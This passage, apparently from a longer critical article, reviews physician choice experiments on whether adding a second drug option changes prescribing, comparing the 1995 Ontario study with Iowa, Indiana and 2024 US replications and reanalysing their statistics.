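Like the free drink on the trip to Rome, the price cut would tip an indifferent physician toward ibuprofen but wouldn't settle the choice for an undecided one. Asking physicians for more thought would be more useful than timing their answers, because Dhar also expected people who decline to choose to take longer. Several explanations could be right at once, for different physicians or even for the same one, and then each change would close only part of the gap.

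The 1995 surgery vignette already distinguishes between some of these explanations. Shafir describes the patients as a woman in her early fifties and a man in his seventies, with a second, very similar woman in her early fifties added in the expanded version. Among neurologists and neurosurgeons choosing between two patients, 38% would have operated on the man first, compared with 58% of those choosing among three. If the 352 doctors split evenly between the versions, the 95% confidence interval for that rise of 20 percentage points runs from about 10 to 30.

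Neither delegation nor attachment to the status quo can explain the rise, because these doctors had to name a patient themselves. The rule for incomplete preferences and the time limit both lead to deferral, which was not an option, so each would need a further assumption about what people do when they must choose. Reason-based choice needs no such assumption, because the difference between the man and the two women can itself be a reason to put him first.

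## What happened when the experiments were repeated

Researchers have since repeated the hip case with physicians in Iowa, in Indiana and across the United States. The Iowa physicians were more likely to refer the patient without prescribing a drug when a second drug was available, as the Ontario physicians had been in 1995. The Indiana physicians prescribed about equally often whether one drug or two were available, and the national sample prescribed more often when there were two. Other researchers repeated the experiments on decision conflict that Redelmeier and Shafir had used to explain their result, and came to doubt the original findings of those experiments.

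### Iowa: physicians who had to defend their decision

Schwartz, Chapman and colleagues (2004), in *The effects of accountability on bias in physician decision making*, surveyed members of the Iowa Academy of Family Physicians. Some physicians chose between referral only and referral with a common medication. Others also had the option of a second attractive medication, and they chose referral only significantly more often. This violates regularity, the principle that adding an option should not make an existing one more likely to be chosen.

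Schwartz and colleagues also asked half of the physicians to write a defense of their decision and to agree to discuss it later. The extra drug had a significantly larger effect on these physicians.

Reason-based choice predicts this result, because a physician who must defend a prescription has a greater need for a reason to choose one drug over the other. The time-limit explanation fits less well, because writing a defense presumably made the physicians think longer, which should have shrunk the effect. Delegation could also explain the result, since leaving the choice of drug to a specialist is easy to defend.

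### Indiana: no overall difference

Roswarski and Murray mailed the osteoarthritis case to 314 randomly selected primary care and emergency physicians at Indiana University's medical center, and 192 replied. Of those offered one new drug, 54.5% prescribed it, and of those offered two similar drugs, 56.0% prescribed one of them. Chance alone would very often produce a gap at least this large (P = .841).

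The survey was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If the 192 physicians were split evenly between the versions, the 95% confidence interval for the change in the share choosing referral without a drug runs from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 13. This excludes the 19-point rise found in 1995 but overlaps with that result's interval of 8 to 30 points. A true rise of about 10 points would be compatible with both surveys.

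The physicians who supervised medical students answered differently from those who did not:

| Share choosing referral only | One drug | Two drugs | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised students | 49.3% | 37% | .143 |
| Did not supervise students | 33.3% | 63% | .040 |

Roswarski and Murray concluded that supervision and experience protect physicians from the bias, but the evidence for this is thin. The percentages in the table, combined with the overall results, imply that only about a quarter of the physicians, or some 50 people, did not supervise students. About 25 of them answered each version, so the 30-point rise amounts to seven or eight people, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 3 to 56 points.

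They also looked at experience, workload, fatigue, continuing education and hours of supervision. If six independent factors made no difference, at least one would still produce a P value below .05 about a quarter of the time. The real number of factors was higher, because Roswarski also examined how many patients the physicians saw each week and how much time they spent with outpatients in his dissertation on the same project, *Human decision-making in medicine*.

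The evidence for a difference between supervisors and the other physicians is nevertheless stronger than either P value suggests, because the two groups moved in opposite directions. By a rough calculation, the P value for that difference is about .01. This is enough to justify another test, but not to conclude that teaching protects doctors, especially since the physicians were not randomly assigned to supervise. Supervisors may therefore differ from their colleagues in seniority or in the patients they see.

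The proposed protection is also hard to reconcile with the Iowa survey. Supervisors regularly explain their decisions to students, yet in Iowa having to explain a decision made the effect larger. Perhaps years of practice in explaining decisions help, while expecting to defend one particular answer makes a physician cautious, but neither study tested this.

### Forty repetitions of the conflict experiments

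Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson (2023), in *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral*, tested the theory behind the physician study. Simonson had written *Reason-based choice* with Shafir and Tversky 30 years earlier, so he was questioning a body of work that he had helped to build. The three researchers reexamined published data and ran 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total. They tested whether people defer a choice more often in these situations:

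- when they face two options that involve a trade-off and not just a single option, as in the experiments with CD players and pens
- when two options involve a trade-off and neither dominates the other, as in the experiment with gambles
- when the trade-off between the options is difficult and not easy, as the consumer researcher Mary Frances Luce had reported in 1998

The direct replications followed the original experiment closely, while the conceptual ones tested the same idea in a different way. Evangelidis and colleagues concluded that the results "cast doubt on the replicability of prior research". They think that finding a robust link between how experimenters create conflict and people's tendency to defer a choice will take further work.

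Small samples are unlikely to explain the replication results. The replications had about 670 participants on average, compared with 80 students in the pen experiment. An experiment with 670 participants in two equal groups would detect a rise like the one for CD players, from 34% to 46%, about nine times in ten.

A defender of the theory could object that the old materials are dated. A one-day sale on CD players no longer tempts many people, so an exact repetition might fail for reasons unrelated to conflict. Conceptual replications partly answer this objection because they can use newer products.

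People may still defer when they feel conflict, even if experimenters cannot reliably create it. In *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral*, participants more often deferred decisions they found difficult. When the options were similarly attractive, participants did not defer more often, but they refused all the options more often. Refusal is closer than deferral to what the physicians did when they started neither drug. The evidence is weak because the researchers measured difficulty and similarity without systematically varying them.

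After the 40 replications, there is much less reason to expect the Ontario and Iowa results to hold for other doctors and other drugs, though the replications do not overturn the original observations about physicians.

### A new trial with American physicians

Altinger and colleagues recruited primary care physicians through the online survey company Qualtrics in May 2024 and paid them about $22 each. They analyzed responses from 402 physicians in 46 states, each of whom answered a hip case and a back pain case. A control group of 200 had one NSAID to consider in each case. The other 202 had two NSAIDs to consider in the hip case and two, three or four in the back pain case.

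In the hip case, 57.5% of physicians added an NSAID when there was one to consider, and 67.8% added one when there were two. The share who chose referral only therefore fell from 42.5% to 32.2%, which is consistent with regularity.

The patient with back pain had received a three-day supply of the opioid oxycodone two weeks earlier and was asking for another. When the physician began the order, an alert suggested an NSAID instead. The default was to continue with the opioid. The share of physicians who switched to an NSAID rose from 30.5% when the list had one NSAID to 56.4% when it had two or more.

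The hip case now has four sets of results from physicians. The intervals for the Ontario and Indiana surveys assume that equal numbers of physicians received each version.

| Survey | Referral only, one drug | Referral only, two drugs | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redelmeier and Shafir, Ontario | 28% | 47% | +19 (+8 to +30) |
| Schwartz and colleagues, Iowa | lower | higher | significant rise |
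| Roswarski and Murray, Indiana | 45.5% | 44.0% | −1.5 (−16 to +13) |
| Altinger and colleagues, United States | 42.5% | 32.2% | −10 (−20 to −1) |

The results of the Ontario survey and the American trial are 29 percentage points apart, about four standard errors, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. Either the physicians or the cases differed in a way that affected the results, or something went wrong in at least one of the studies.

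The 2025 article is an unreliable guide to the earlier research. It confuses the shares of Ontario physicians who chose a drug with the shares who declined one, describes these physicians as academic although they were members of a college of family physicians, and does not cite the Iowa survey. Collins, one of its authors, quoted the correct percentages on his blog five days after publication. None of these errors affects the trial's own data.

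### Whether careless answers could explain the reversal

Some people who take paid online surveys click without reading, and a random click is more likely to land on a drug when the list contains more drugs. With one drug and the default, random clicking would select a drug 50% of the time. The table compares random clicking with the back pain results and with the prediction of Luce's axiom if all the NSAIDs are equally attractive.

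| NSAIDs on the list | Random picking | Luce's axiom | Back pain result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 30.5% (starting point) | 30.5% |
| 2 | 67% | 47% | 55.2% |
| 3 | 75% | 57% | 58.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 55.2% |

The physicians as a group were clearly not picking at random, because too few chose the NSAID when there was only one, and the share did not keep rising as the list grew. Altinger and colleagues make the second point themselves. They also had a data manager remove 49 of the original 451 respondents for answering too fast or failing attention checks.

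The hip results, 57.5% and 67.8%, are closer to what random picking would produce, so a mixture of careful and careless respondents deserves a check. Suppose that a share r of physicians picked at random and that the second drug made no difference to anyone else. Adding it would then raise the share who chose a drug by

r × (2/3 − 1/2) = r/6

Random picking could produce the whole 10-point rise only if r, the share of physicians who picked at random, were about 62%. But the same physicians also answered the back pain case, where that many random pickers would account for every choice of an NSAID in the control group. It is not believable that practically no careful physician chose an NSAID.

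A smaller number of respondents may well have answered carelessly. If 20% picked at random, they would account for about 3 points of the 10-point rise. Chance could then explain the other 7, since the 95% interval for the rise starts at only 1 point. The evidence that a second drug increases prescribing in the hip case is fragile.

The evidence against a large effect like the one found in 1995 is much stronger. If 20% of respondents had picked at random and the other 80% had behaved like the Ontario physicians, the share choosing referral only would have risen by about 12 percentage points, but it fell by 10.

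### Unequal groups

The two groups in the trial differed more than expected under random assignment. Women made up 58% of the control group and 41% of the physicians who saw longer lists. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand trials. In the control group, 36% of physicians taught medical students for at least 11 hours a week, compared with 25% in the other group.

Removing careless respondents after the assignment cannot fully explain the gender difference between the groups. Suppose each group had started out half female. Even if everyone removed from the control group had been a man and everyone removed from the other group a woman, the shares of women would have been only about 56% and 44%.

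Gender can't explain the main results either. To create the 10-point difference in the hip case, men would have to be about 60 percentage points more likely than women to add an NSAID. In the back pain case, the required difference would exceed 100 points, which is impossible. The imbalance is a concern mainly because it may indicate another problem with the assignment or the sample. Altinger and colleagues accounted for each physician having answered two cases in their statistical model, but did not adjust for gender or teaching.

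### Why more drugs might lead to more prescribing

Altinger and colleagues suggest, as an idea for future research, that physicians simplified the decision by mentally sorting the options into NSAIDs and everything else. A larger group is more noticeable, and its size may look like a recommendation. The back pain results only partly support this, because four NSAIDs should be a stronger hint than two but had no greater effect.

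Ordinary preferences could also explain the rise, because a physician who likes only certain NSAIDs is more likely to find one of them on a list of two than on a list of one. Altinger and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely because a computer drew each physician's drugs at random from a longer list. The random draw prevents one popular drug from favoring either group, but it does not remove the advantage of being offered two drugs.

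Because longer lists have this advantage, a fall in the share of physicians choosing referral only does not prove that they felt no conflict. *A Better Test of Choice Overload* (2022) points out that a larger choice set would normally lead more people to choose something other than the default. A test that looks only for a rise in the default's share will therefore detect only extreme cases of overload.

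In the hip case, if physicians had regarded the two NSAIDs as duplicates, the share who added one would have stayed at 57.5%. Under Luce's axiom, it would have risen to 73%. The actual figure, 67.8%, lies between the two. Conflict may have lowered it by a few points, or it may have fallen short of 73% because the drugs were similar.

### How the new hip case differed from the old one

The trial also changed several details of the 1995 case:

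- The Ontario patient had already stopped several NSAIDs. The new patient had stopped only one, saw a physiotherapist and walked daily.
- The new case stated the dose, frequency and route of each drug. The researchers chose NSAIDs with similar risks, benefits and dosing schedules so that none would be obviously better.
- The researchers told physicians to assume that the options cost the same and that no single answer was right.

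The last two changes probably made the decision easier. Tversky and Shafir attribute deferral to trade-offs, such as the one between piroxicam's single daily dose and ibuprofen's gentler effect on the stomach, and the new case largely removed them. Telling physicians that there was no single right answer also reduced their need to justify choosing one drug over the other. Tversky and Shafir's theory therefore predicts a weaker effect in the new case, so the trial is a better test of whether the number of options matters than of whether conflict between them does.

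The trial is harder to reconcile with Dhar's view that people hesitate when options are similarly attractive overall. Altinger and colleagues deliberately made the drugs similar in attractiveness, yet the physicians prescribed more.

Altinger and colleagues argue that prescribing alerts may work better with several suitable alternatives than with one, and they recommend testing this in clinics. In the back pain case, the whole gain came from offering two NSAIDs instead of one.

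The physicians may also have differed in a relevant way. About 71% of those in the American trial taught medical students for more than five hours a week. In the hip case, they responded much like the supervisors in Indiana, where the share choosing "referral only" fell from 49.3% to 37%. Altinger and colleagues recorded each physician's teaching hours, so they could check from their existing data whether those who taught least responded differently to the second drug.
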